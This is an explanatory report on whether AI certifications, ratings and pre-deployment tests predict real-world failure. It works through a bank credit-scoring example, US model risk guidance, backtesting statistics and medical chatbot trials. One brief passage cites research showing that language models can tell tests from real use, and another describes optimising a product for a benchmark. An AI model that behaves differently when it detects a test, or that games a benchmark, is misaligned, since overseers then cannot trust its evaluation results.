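A 2026 Connecticut law creates a pilot programme for independent organisations that would check whether AI systems meet safety and governance objectives set by the state. If the pilot also recorded how the approved systems performed afterwards, it could provide evidence that the argument for certification currently lacks.

### Comparing ratings with later failures

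Papakonstantinou and colleagues accept that a market signal is useful only if it predicts real-world results. Their review does not test whether ISO/IEC 42001, the Digital Trust Label or the other instruments do so, because they scored each instrument's design, not what later happened to the systems it covered. The regular checks they propose would compare certifiers with one another, not with what happened when the systems were used.

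The right comparison depends on the scheme. For ISO/IEC 42001, researchers could count serious incidents at certified and uncertified companies that sell similar products. As with the NIST framework, they would have to account for careful companies being more eager to take part. For the Digital Trust Label, they could look at data breaches and outages. VDE SPEC 90012 would be easier to check than a single overall mark, because researchers could compare its reliability grade directly with error rates in use.

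Researchers could check whether models with better AILuminate grades also give fewer unsafe answers in ordinary conversations. Even if the test is well designed, the relationship might be weak because real users ask about things the test doesn't cover, or because companies add filters to the product that the tested model lacked.

The Transparency Index could misleadingly make transparent companies look more dangerous than secretive ones, because a company that publishes its failures gets credit for openness but also appears in more incident records. Researchers would need a count of failures that does not depend on what companies choose to publish.

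Common Sense Media's risk warnings may look exaggerated because people heed them. If schools avoid a chatbot because reviewers called it risky, fewer children use it and fewer come to harm. Comparing harm per user rather than total harm would help, though the children who ignored the warning may differ from those who heeded it.

Even before these studies are available, a hospital manager can ask the issuer of a label how many products it has approved, how many of them later had serious problems, and how that compares with the products it turned down. An issuer that keeps no such record cannot know whether its label predicts anything.

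## How do the three compare on one bank's credit-scoring model?

Credit scoring is a good case for comparing the three kinds of assessment because banks can record whether each borrower eventually repays, while most issuers of labels have no comparable record of outcomes. All three assessments can also apply to the same credit-scoring model, whereas a hospital would usually not have to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment of its warning software.

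Suppose a bank in the EU buys a model to score people who apply for personal loans. The model uses an applicant's income, debts and repayment record to estimate the probability of default within a year, and the bank refuses anyone whose estimate is above 5%. The bank receives 20,000 applications a year, 4,000 of them from people with less than two years of credit history. Many of these people are young or have recently moved to the country. The bank approves 600 of these 4,000 applications (15%) and 9,400 of the other 16,000 (59%).

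People with short histories may really default more often, so that difference doesn't prove the model is wrong. But suppose the model overestimates their risk, and many of the 3,400 people the bank turns away would have repaid. The three assessments give the provider, the bank and an outside rater different chances of noticing the error.

### Credit scoring under the AI Act

Annex III of the AI Act lists systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores as high-risk, but excludes systems for detecting financial fraud. This entry covers only natural persons, so a model that scores companies would not be high-risk on this ground. The provider of the bank's model could not avoid high-risk status by arguing that the model only prepares a decision for a loan officer. That exception does not apply to systems that profile people, and predicting from personal data whether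 someone will repay is profiling.

From 2 December 2027, the provider will need a conformity assessment before it sells the model, and the bank will need a fundamental rights impact assessment before it first uses it. If the bank built the model itself, it would have both duties. Following financial governance rules would satisfy most of the Act's quality management requirement, but not the parts on risk management, monitoring after release or reporting serious incidents, according to the amended text from Osborne Clarke.

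The bank must also tell applicants that it uses the model, and anyone significantly harmed by a decision can ask for an explanation of the model's role. The bank might truthfully tell a refused applicant that their credit history was too short, but the applicant would still not know that most people with similar records repay.

### The provider's conformity assessment

The provider assesses this model itself, through internal control, and sets its own accuracy threshold. Suppose it tests the model on 50,000 past loans and gets these results:

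| Borrowers | Loans | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer credit histories | 48,500 | 910 | 910 |
| Short credit histories | 1,500 | 90 | 45 |
| All | 50,000 | 1,000 | 955 |

Overall, the model predicted 45 more defaults than occurred. Chance alone could easily explain that, because the standard deviation, the typical size of random variation, is about 31 for this many loans. The provider records a pass. Among borrowers with short histories, however, the model predicted twice as many defaults as occurred. The standard deviation for that group is only about nine, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. The provider could find the problem in a few minutes by splitting the results by length of history, which is already in the data.

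The Act requires the provider's test data to have appropriate statistical properties for the people on whom the bank will use the model. The provider must also look for gaps in the data, and for biases that could harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. A short credit history is not a protected characteristic, but it is more common among young people and recent immigrants, so penalising it too heavily could amount to indirect discrimination by age or ethnic origin.

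None of these provisions mentions credit history, though. The instructions for use must give the model's performance for specific groups only "when appropriate", and under internal control the provider decides when it is appropriate. A provider that compared men with women and found no difference might sincerely believe it had checked for bias.

### The bank's fundamental rights impact assessment

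The bank starts with its own lending. Article 27 requires it to identify the groups its use of the model is likely to affect, and staff who handle applications would probably think of people with short credit histories. They could also describe the harm in some detail, since a refused applicant may turn to a more expensive lender or be unable to repair the car needed to get to work.

The bank would then describe its safeguards, which might include having a loan officer review every refusal. That review may not help much here, because an officer who sees a high risk estimate and a nearly empty credit file has little else to go on and will probably agree with the model. The provider has to design the model so that the people overseeing it can stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's output.

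The bank could also count its decisions and find that it refuses 85% of applicants with short credit histories but 41% of the others. That would be a good reason to ask the provider for results by length of history. But Article 27 does not require the bank to ask, so it might never learn that the estimates are twice as high as they should be.

Unlike a benefits office, the bank loses interest income when it refuses people who would have repaid. This should make it more willing to look for the mistake, although it may decide that the extra profit from a small group is not worth the effort.

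### The outside rating

Suppose a rating company owned by neither the provider nor the bank gives the model 90 out of 100 for accuracy, 92 for fairness and 85 for security, and publishes an overall grade of B. It measures fairness by comparing the results for men and women.

If it had looked at credit history, the result would have depended on how it defined "fair". If fairness requires similar approval rates, 15% against 59% is a poor result even if every risk estimate is right. If fairness requires risk estimates that match actual default rates, the approval rates don't matter, but the model still fails because borrowers with short histories default at 3% rather than the predicted 6%. The second measure is more useful for finding this mistake because the first would also pick up a real difference in risk, which the bank may have good reason to consider.

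Even a rater who found the problem could hide it by combining the scores. If length of credit history were one of ten equally weighted fairness checks, and the model scored 40 on it and 95 on each of the others, the fairness score would still be 89.5.

Unlike the other two assessments, a rating lets the bank compare the model with competing products, provided the rater tested them all in the same way. A rater that published default forecasts and results by length of credit history would give every customer information that the Act leaves to the provider's judgement.

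The three assessments compare as follows:

| | Conformity assessment | Fundamental rights impact assessment | Outside rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question asked | Does the model meet the AI Act's requirements? | Whom could the bank's use of the model harm, and what will the bank do about it? | How good is the model by the rater's criteria? |
| Object examined | The model, its documentation and the provider's quality management | The bank's lending process with the model in it | The model, or sometimes the company behind it |
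| Assessor | The provider | The bank | The rating organisation |
| Evidence required | Tests against thresholds set in advance, and records of data and design | A written description of the use, the people affected, the risks and the safeguards | Whatever the rater asks for, often supplied by the provider |
| Form of the result | Declaration of conformity and CE marking | Completed template | Score, grade or label |
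| Legal effect | The provider cannot lawfully sell the model without it | The bank cannot lawfully start using the model without it | None under the AI Act |
| Who can see it | Anyone can see the marking and the database entry, but authorities can demand the full file | The bank and the market surveillance authority | Anyone can see a published grade, but often not the evidence |
| What triggers a new assessment | A substantial modification of the model | A change that the bank considers relevant | Expiry, a new version or new criteria |
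| Typical blind spot | Groups that the provider did not test separately | How often the model is wrong | Groups and harms outside the criteria |

The bank relies on the provider's information for its impact assessment, and the rater may use the same test results, so a model that does well in all three assessments has not necessarily passed three independent checks. If the provider never tested the model separately on borrowers with short credit histories, all three assessments could have the same gap.

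### How banks already check their models

US bank regulators have long advised lenders on how to check their models, including credit-scoring models. From 2011 the main guidance was a letter called SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced it with SR 26-2. The new guidance doesn't apply to the EU bank in the example, but it recommends that banks themselves compare their models' forecasts with what happened, a check that Article 27 leaves out.

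The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) divides validation into several parts. Reviewers examine the model's conceptual soundness, including its assumptions and choice of data. For the credit model, they might question whether missing history should count as a sign of risk. In outcomes analysis, they compare the model's output with real results. The bank then monitors the model to check that it still works as customers, products and the economy change. When results differ meaningfully from expectations, the bank considers adjusting or rebuilding the model.

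Validation normally comes before first use. If a bank urgently needs to use a model sooner, the agencies suggest limiting its use or monitoring it more closely. They also recommend "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who are independent enough to be objective and influential enough to get the model changed. A bank that buys a model may not receive the model's code or data, but the agencies still advise the bank to learn how the provider developed it and to analyse the outcomes itself.

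Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) compares the new guidance, SR 26-2, with the old, SR 11-7. SR 11-7 called for a review of each model at least once a year, while SR 26-2 sets no schedule. The agencies also dropped SR 11-7's suggestions for keeping validators independent, such as linking their pay to the quality of their reviews, and its expectation that banks have contingency plans in case a vendor's model became unavailable.

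They also narrowed the definition of a model to "complex" quantitative methods and excluded fixed rules that have no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. A bank that refused everyone with less than two years of credit history might therefore not be using a "model". That rule would turn away all 4,000 applicants with short histories, including the 600 whom the example bank approves.

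How closely a bank should check a model depends on the model's materiality, which combines its purpose with its importance to the bank's business, measured, for example, by portfolio size. This is a sensible way to divide limited staff time, but it reflects what matters to the bank. The Federal Reserve defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences". A bank that wrongly refuses a thousand small loans may lose little, even though the refusals may matter a great deal to the applicants. Fair-lending law covers discrimination against them, and a bank could follow SR 26-2 carefully without looking for it.

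The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Smaller banks may still need it if they depend heavily on complex models or do unusual business. SR 11-7 had no size threshold when the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued it, but the FDIC applied a $1 billion threshold when it adopted SR 11-7 in 2017.

SR 26-2 covers conventional statistical models and AI, except generative and agentic AI, which the agencies describe as "novel and rapidly evolving". It would cover the model in the example, but not an AI agent that read an applicant's bank statements, asked questions and recommended a decision, even though the agent might be harder to validate. The agencies tell banks to use their general risk management practices to choose controls for generative and agentic systems.

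### What happens if a bank ignores the guidance

The agencies state that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". In a footnote, they add that supervisors may still act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. A bank that took the statement as permission to stop validating its models could therefore still face action. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) makes the same point by saying that non-compliance "alone" will not lead to criticism.

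Two of the agencies, the OCC and the FDIC, have since made that exception harder to use. On 27 August 2026 they issued a final rule defining an unsafe or unsound practice, which PwC's *OCC and FDIC MRA standards and Iran sanctions* (2026) describes as a higher bar. A supervisor who finds that a bank never validated its credit model may therefore have to show more than a departure from good practice.

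Flexibility has some benefits. A yearly review of a minor forecasting tool can occupy staff who would be more useful working on the main credit model, and a fixed schedule can encourage banks to produce paperwork. But flexibility also makes SR 26-2 weak evidence of what banks do. Even if SR 26-2 covers a lender, an applicant or a buyer of its loans cannot assume that anyone has compared the forecasts with the results.

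Supervisors are still interested in AI. In June, *Bank regulators ramp up AI scrutiny in lending and underwriting* (Sexton, 2026) cited a Reuters report that the OCC and the Federal Reserve were asking banks hard questions about it. But examiners now have less written guidance specific to credit scores. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew a 1997 bulletin on examining credit-scoring models, along with its appendix on safety and compliance.

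In the same bulletin, the OCC announced that the agencies would issue a request for information "in the near future" on how banks manage model risk, with particular attention to generative and agentic AI. *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), published by the consultancy CRA on 9 July, still described the request as planned. The agencies had apparently not issued it by early December.

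The OCC has filled part of the gap for its own examiners. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) dates the new framework to 4 November. "Super intelligence" is the government's new term for AI, and the framework covers credit decisions among other uses. In it, the OCC (2026) suggests stronger controls where a failure would have worse consequences, however simple the technology. For example, a basic rules-based agent that can make payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. The framework mainly targets generative and agentic systems and sets no requirements for banks.

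### A backtest

Outcomes analysis often takes the form of a backtest, in which a bank compares old forecasts with what happened later. Suppose the model gives each of 10,000 borrowers a 2% chance of default. The bank should expect 200 defaults, but the number will vary by chance. If the borrowers default independently of each other, the standard deviation is

√(10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 14.

If the model were correct, total defaults would fall between about 173 and 227 in 95% of years. The bank counts 260, which is 60 defaults, or 4.3 standard deviations, above the forecast. With a correct model, a total at least that high would occur less than once in 10,000 years, so the bank can be confident that something is wrong.

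The model may still not be at fault, because the calculation also assumed that defaults are independent. In a recession, many borrowers lose their jobs at the same time, so defaults tend to occur together. If the correlation between any two borrowers' defaults is ρ, the variance (the square of the standard deviation) is multiplied by 1 + 9,999ρ. A correlation of only 0.001 multiplies it by about 11 and raises the standard deviation from 14 to about 46. The 260 defaults are then only 1.3 standard deviations above the forecast, and a year that bad would occur about once in ten years even if the model's long-run average were right.

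More loans would hardly help, because all the borrowers would go through the same recession. The bank needs results from more years, including bad ones. A provider that tested its model on a million loans from a single good year would have far less evidence than you would expect from a sample that large.

Even after one bad year, the bank can check whether the model ranked borrowers correctly. If people with a predicted risk of 4% defaulted about twice as often as people with a predicted risk of 2%, the model still separates safer borrowers from riskier ones, and the bank may only need to raise all the estimates. If the two groups defaulted equally often, raising the estimates would not fix the model.

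### Refused applicants leave no results

Few other users of high-impact AI can check forecasts as well as the bank can. Its model gives a probability, and the outcome is fairly clear and known within a set time. The bank already records repayments and has thousands of cases a year. Checking is harder for the ward, because a nurse who responds to an alert may prevent the deterioration that the software predicted, which makes the alert look false.

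The bank sees results only for the people it approves. It records a loss when a borrower can't repay, but it never finds out when it has refused someone who would have repaid. The backtest covers 10,000 borrowers but none of the 10,000 people the bank turned away, 3,400 of whom had short credit histories.

The 600 people with short histories who got loans are a poor guide to how the rest would have repaid. The bank approved them because something else in their applications looked good, such as a high income, and if they repay well, that may be why.

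A provider that retrains the model on the bank's approved loans may make the problem worse. The model learns little about the people the bank refuses, so it keeps rating them as risky and the bank keeps refusing them. The AI Act requires providers to look for bias, especially where a system's output influences its future data. It also requires them to address such feedback loops in systems that keep learning after release, but it is less clear whether this duty covers a model the provider retrains once a year.

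Crook and Banasik (2004), in *Does Reject Inference Really Improve the Performance of Application Scoring Models?*, studied what lenders lose by leaving refused applicants out of the data used to build a model. At the lender's existing cut-off, a model built only on accepted applicants classified people almost as well as one built on all applicants. Models built on narrower groups of safer applicants were less accurate for applicants in general, and tests on people from the same safe group overstated their accuracy. A strict lender may therefore have a less accurate model and also overestimate how well it works.

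### Changed conditions and thin files

Models can also fail because lenders change their behaviour. *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2015) examines US subprime mortgages from 1997 to 2006, when lenders were selling more and more of their loans to investors. Investors saw some facts about each borrower, such as a credit score, but not everything the lender could learn. Lenders came to set interest rates using only the facts that investors saw. Over time, loans went to riskier borrowers, even among those who looked the same to investors.

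A statistical model built on data from the earlier period predicted too few defaults in the later one, especially among borrowers for whom the unreported information mattered most. The earlier data were accurate, so the model could have passed a careful conformity assessment based on them. A bank that keeps its personal loans has less reason to ignore what it knows about applicants, so its model may be less exposed to this failure. The bank could still see a similar shift if, for example, it began to accept applications through a website that pays for each new customer.

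People with little credit history ("thin files") present a different difficulty. In *How Costly Is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) found that US credit scores predict default less precisely for minority and low-income groups, mainly because of the limited information in their credit reports rather than how the models used it. They estimated that equally precise scores would remove about half the disparity in mortgage approval rates for disadvantaged groups.

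A model can treat people with thin files badly without overestimating their average risk. Imprecise estimates make reliable and unreliable borrowers look alike, and if the group's average risk is above the cut-off, the bank refuses nearly everyone in the group. The split table in the provider's test would not reveal this, because the group's predicted and actual defaults could still match. The provider would also have to check how well the model separates good borrowers from bad ones within the group.

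Additional data may help. *Invisible Primes* (Di Maggio, Ratnadiwakara and Carmichael, 2022) uses records from a US online lender whose model drew on information beyond the usual credit report, and estimates that a traditional model would have made applicants 70% more likely to be refused. The people who gained most had low credit scores and short credit histories but were unlikely to default. The study includes actual repayments from borrowers a traditional lender would probably have refused, which an ordinary backtest cannot provide. However, it covers only people this lender approved, and one company's results may not carry over to a European bank with different data.

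The bank could collect some of the missing evidence itself. Suppose it lends €1,000 each to 400 randomly chosen applicants with short histories, whose predicted risk is just above the cut-off and averages 8%. If the model is right, about 32 will default, with a standard deviation of about five. If only 16 default, the bank has good evidence that the model overestimates these applicants' risk, and has lost at most €16,000 of the money it lent. Default can hurt the borrowers too, so the bank should keep the loans small and leave out anyone who clearly cannot afford one. Even after this test, the bank would not know whether applicants far above the cut-off would have repaid.

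## How much can testing before deployment prove about later use?

Researchers find it hard to test whether assessments predict failure, because few organisations deploy a system that has been rejected, so they rarely see whether it would have failed. A bank has the same problem with the loan applicants it refuses, since it can't observe whether they would have repaid.

### Comparing results with outcomes

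To measure an assessment's predictive validity, researchers would record each system's result before anyone used the system, and decide in advance what counts as a failure. For the software that warns nurses of patient deterioration, failure might mean missing more than 35% of deteriorating patients in its first year. Researchers who chose the definition afterwards might be tempted to excuse a bad year for a system that had passed. They would then follow all the systems, both passed and rejected, for the same length of time and compare how often each group failed.

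Without the rejected systems, there is nothing to compare the approved ones with. If 2% of approved systems fail, the assessors may have removed many bad ones, or nearly all the systems may have been good to begin with.

Failures also go unreported. The systematic review *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* found only four studies that met its criteria. The largest, of a Dutch app that advises people whether to see a doctor, recruited 4,456 people, but the researchers could check the safety of the advice for only 126 of them (3%). They compared the app's advice with a telephone nurse's, not with what happened to the patients. *Missing data as data* illustrates the problem of missing reports with the example of burglary. If 99% of a city's residents say they have not been burgled, burglary is probably rare, but the same answer from only 10% is much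 weaker evidence.

In *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) searched four databases for studies of medical AI after its development. They included just 18, and only some of those monitored systems in live use. They did not systematically search regulators' databases or companies' own reports, so more evidence may exist, but a hospital would have trouble finding it.

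### What a pass is worth

Suppose that 1,000 systems are about to go into use and 50 of them (5%) will fail. Assessors flag 60% of those 50, and also flag 10% of the 950 that will work. If customers deploy all 1,000 anyway, the results look like this:

| | Fail in use | Work | Total | Share that fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 30 | 95 | 125 | 24% |
| Passed | 20 | 855 | 875 | 2.3% |
| All systems | 50 | 950 | 1,000 | 5% |

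This assessment has predictive validity, since flagged systems fail about ten times as often as passed ones. A pass lowers a buyer's estimate of the risk of failure from 5% to 2.3%. That risk may be acceptable for one product, but a hospital group that runs 40 passed systems should expect about one of them to fail. A flagged system still has a 76% chance of working, so a buyer with no good alternative might ask what the assessors found before rejecting it.

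A regulator that banned every flagged system would prevent 30 failures and keep 95 working systems off the market, about three for each failure prevented. That could be justified for heart monitors but not for software that sorts letters. The regulator could also send the flagged systems for a second test. If that test had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first test's, it would flag 18 of the 30 bad systems and about 10 of the 95 good ones, so roughly two-thirds of the systems flagged twice would fail. But two tests that use the same data will probably share some errors. However the regulator handles flagged systems, 20 of the 50 failures will come from systems that passed, and only monitoring can find those.

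As with the accuracy badges, the value of a pass depends on the base rate, the share of all systems that would fail. Here is the same assessment in three markets:

| Systems that would fail | Failure rate if flagged | Failure rate if passed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.7% | 0.4% |
| 5% | 24% | 2.3% |
| 20% | 60% | 10% |

A pass in the worst market is therefore weaker evidence than no assessment at all in the middle one.

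Once a regulator bans the flagged systems, it sees only that 2.3% of the passed ones fail. A worthless assessment would have the same record in a market where 2.3% of all systems fail. To find out whether the assessment works, the regulator could allow 25 randomly chosen flagged systems into small, closely supervised pilots. It should expect about six to fail, but fewer than one if flagged systems are no worse than the others.

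### The rule of three

Providers often report that a system made no serious mistakes in testing. How much this proves depends on the number of tests. If a system fails in a proportion *p* of cases, the chance that *n* independent tests all go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.

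When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so after *n* tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is *p* ≈ 3/*n*. This is known as the rule of three. A hundred clean tests support a rate below 3%, and a thousand support one below 0.3%. To support a rate below 1 in 10,000, a provider needs about 30,000 clean tests. If one test fails, the provider needs about 47,000 tests in total.

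Drug researchers use the same rule. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a plan to follow 1,250 patients who took the painkiller, because finding no liver problems among them would be evidence that the true rate was below 2.4 per 1,000.

The warning software calculates a score for each patient every hour, which comes to 720 scores a day on a ward with 30 patients. Even if only 1 in 10,000 scores contained a serious error, the ward would have one about every two weeks.

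The rule assumes that the test cases resemble those in use. Suppose a provider runs 30,000 tests without a failure, but only 300 involve patients over 80. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule can also be applied to subgroups, and for these patients the upper bound is 3/300, or 1%. If a fifth of the patients on a ward are over 80, failures in this group alone could affect 0.2% of all cases, 20 times the 0.01% bound the provider would calculate from all 30,000 tests. More tests on younger patients would not lower the bound for those over 80, and if the provider had tested nobody over 80, it would have no bound for them.

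The tests must also be independent. A provider that rewrites 100 patient histories in 300 ways each has 30,000 tests, but they may provide little more evidence than 100 would. Testers also have to notice the failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a study that reports no harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it. If testers spot only half of all failures, 30,000 tests with no observed failures support the claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 5,000, rather than 1 in 10,000.

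### Why a system can test well and then fail

Distribution shift can come from something as ordinary as a change of file format. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that uses ultrasound images to predict which infants with swollen kidneys will need surgery. In the original data, it gave a kidney that needed surgery a higher score than one that didn't in 90% of pairs. On 523 new kidney scans, this fell to 50%, no better than chance, and the model flagged every kidney. The new patients were younger and more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right, but adjusting the model for age and side barely helped. The main problem was that the model had been trained on JPEG images and the new ones were PNG files. Saving the new images as JPEGs raised the figure to 85%.

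A model can also score well in testing by accurately predicting the wrong outcome. The kidney researchers counted a kidney as obstructed if the child eventually had surgery to relieve an obstruction. Surgery is a proxy, an outcome used in place of the one people care about. If some surgeons operate too readily, a model that copies them will score well in testing and recommend unnecessary operations. The researchers do not report that this happened, but no one could have detected it from their accuracy figures.

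Users may ignore good output or follow bad output. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. The median score was 76% for doctors with a language model and 74% for those without, although the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the unaided doctors. *Integrating Large Language Models Into Trauma Education for Medical Students* reports a small trial of simulated emergencies in which students often left decisions to the AI. In 3 of the 18 scenarios, every team with the AI chose a wrong answer.

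*Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* cites a review of 106 experiments in which people with AI outperformed people without it in 85% of the studies. On average, though, people with AI did slightly worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. A hospital therefore needs test results for its nurses working with the software.

Updates can make a test result out of date. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* examined a consumer service that OpenAI launched in January 2026. The researchers tested it on 60 written cases, each under 16 conditions. The service recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies, according to the abstract posted by the University of Nebraska Medical Center. OpenAI replied that the test did not reflect typical use and that it continuously updates the model, the medical news site Pulse reported.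 If so, the current version may be safer than the one tested, but updates would also make an excellent result out of date.

Developers can also optimise for a test. Suppose a provider builds 20 versions of the warning software, each of which really catches 70% of deteriorating patients. It tests them all on records from 100 such patients and keeps the one that scores best. Each score has a standard deviation of about 4.6 percentage points, so if chance affects each version separately, the best score will typically be about 79%. The chosen version will still catch only 70% of new deteriorating patients. OpenAI developed ChatGPT Health alongside HealthBench, its own benchmark for medical AI. This doesn't prove that the company tuned the product to the benchmark, but a buyer should give more weight to tests the developer couldn't practise on.

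*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) found that language models can also tell tests from real use well above chance. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, its test results may be a poor guide to how it behaves in real use.

### Chatbots that did better without their users

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) measured how much a system's results can change when ordinary people use it. They gave 1,298 adults in the UK written scenarios about health problems that might arise at home, from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. Participants chose one of five responses, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they thought relevant. Three doctors had agreed on the right response to each of the ten scenarios, and four others had listed the relevant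 conditions.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 responses. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models. The figures for the control group come from heise's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement*:

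| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right response |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Participants with a chatbot | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| Control group | 47% | About 43% |

Participants who used a chatbot were worse at naming a relevant condition than those without one, and no better at deciding what to do. When tested alone, the models named relevant conditions 94.9% of the time but were much worse at choosing the right response, so a hospital that looked only at the first score would have overestimated them even before anyone used them.

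GPT-4o named a relevant condition in 94.7% of cases when it had the full scenario, but in only 65.7% of its conversations with participants. The transcripts suggest that it did worse in conversation because people often left out something important. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message was incomplete, and the user mentioned more symptoms later in only 7 of those. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that medical benchmarks skip this stage because they start with a case that has already been written up. It cites an older study in which doctors had already reached the eventual diagnosis in 66 of 80 cases after reading the referral letter and questioning the patient.

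Participants then failed to use much of the useful information they received. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, only 34% of them correct, and the conditions participants chose were not much more likely to be right. Some of the advice was also dangerously inconsistent. When two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

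Common ways of testing medical chatbots would not have predicted these results. The researchers gave the models 236 questions on the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users succeeded in the matching scenario. They also replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and their scores on each scenario were unrelated to how well real people had done. The researchers added both tests after registering their plan, so their results are more exploratory than the trial's.

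The participants were not ill, and people who are frightened or in pain might behave differently. The models are also old, as the researchers collected the data between August and October 2024. They expect newer models to do better on benchmarks but are unsure whether users would benefit. One of the researchers writes in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself* that studies of newer versions suggest the same problems remain. The percentages are a poor guide to today's chatbots, but the study is still good evidence that a model's score when tested without users can be very misleading about what people will achieve with it.

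Newer studies suggest that better design can solve part of the problem. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), a Google study, randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to five versions of a chatbot that suggests possible diagnoses. One version let users lead the conversation. The other four, which drew out more information before giving a final list, were on average 28% more accurate, judged against the diagnoses that some users later reported from their doctors. Doctors who read the same conversations were less accurate than the chatbot. An AI that asks good questions can therefore make up for much of what people leave out. But the study measured the chatbot's diagnoses, so it doesn't show whether people understood them or went to the right place for care.

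In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), people who used a structured chatbot before seeing a doctor more often felt prepared than those who used a basic one. Clinicians also rated the structured chatbot's conversations as more comprehensive. This study also did not measure whether people made better decisions. A Chinese trial, *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, comes closer to repeating Bean and colleagues' comparison. It enrolled 6,360 people to look for health information with AI or an ordinary internet search. The trial finished in July 2025 but apparently had no published results by early December 2026.

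### Silent trials

The kidney researchers discovered the file format problem before any doctor relied on the model because they ran a silent trial, which hides a system's results from the staff treating the patients. They fixed the problem, retrained the model and ran a second silent trial on 711 kidney scans. The model now ranked pairs correctly 91% of the time and flagged 97% of the kidneys that needed surgery, but it also flagged almost half of those that did not.

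Silent trials can reveal faults that tests on old records miss. *DEPLOYR*, which describes software for running models inside a hospital's record system, gives the example of developers who exclude patients based on information that only becomes known later. A developer might test the warning software only on patients who stayed at least three days, because their records are more complete. On a ward, nobody knows on the first day how long a patient will stay, so the software has to score everyone.

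If nurses act on a correct alert and prevent the patient from deteriorating, the alert can look false. A silent trial also avoids this problem because nobody sees the alerts, so the hospital can count how many flagged patients deteriorate under normal care. Great Ormond Street Hospital in London ran a similar test of a model that predicts how long children will stay. According to *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*, the hospital hid the predictions for 1,052 admissions from clinicians over six months, then compared them with the actual stays.

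Hospitals could use this method to gather some of the missing evidence on rejected systems. A hospital that turned down one product and bought another could run both silently for three months to find out whether it had chosen the more accurate one, without relying on the rejected product for any patient's care.

But a silent trial cannot show whether patients benefit, because nobody acts on the output. *AI as an intervention* recommends silent trials for checking how well a model performs on data that differs naturally from its training data, but treats randomised trials as the way to measure its effect on patients. Silent trials also suit some systems much better than others. The warning software reads records that nurses create anyway, but a chatbot needs somebody to talk to it, so the failures in Bean and colleagues' study could not have appeared in a trial without users.

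Hospitals have little settled guidance on silent trials, which El Arab and colleagues describe as conceptually unsettled. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* advises researchers to use silent trials to compare results across patient groups and to test difficult inputs, such as scans distorted by metal implants, before anyone uses the system in care.

### Staged release

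After a silent trial, a hospital can release a system in stages, starting with a few patients and close supervision. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, did this with AMIE, a Google chatbot that asks patients about their symptoms before an appointment. At a clinic in Boston, 100 patients used it while a doctor watched each conversation over a video call. The doctors were to step in if, for example, a patient became very distressed or the chatbot's advice could cause harm, but they never had to. The chatbot's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases.

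Zero interventions in 100 conversations is still compatible with a rate of about 3%, by the rule of three, or up to 300 interventions a year at a clinic with 10,000 such conversations. This bound applies only to patients like those in the study, which excluded emergencies, pregnant women, people with mental health complaints and anyone whose main language was not English. The supervising doctor also spoke to each patient afterwards and corrected any errors, so the study does not show what would have happened if the chatbot's mistakes had gone uncorrected. It had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether patients were better off than with an ordinary appointment.

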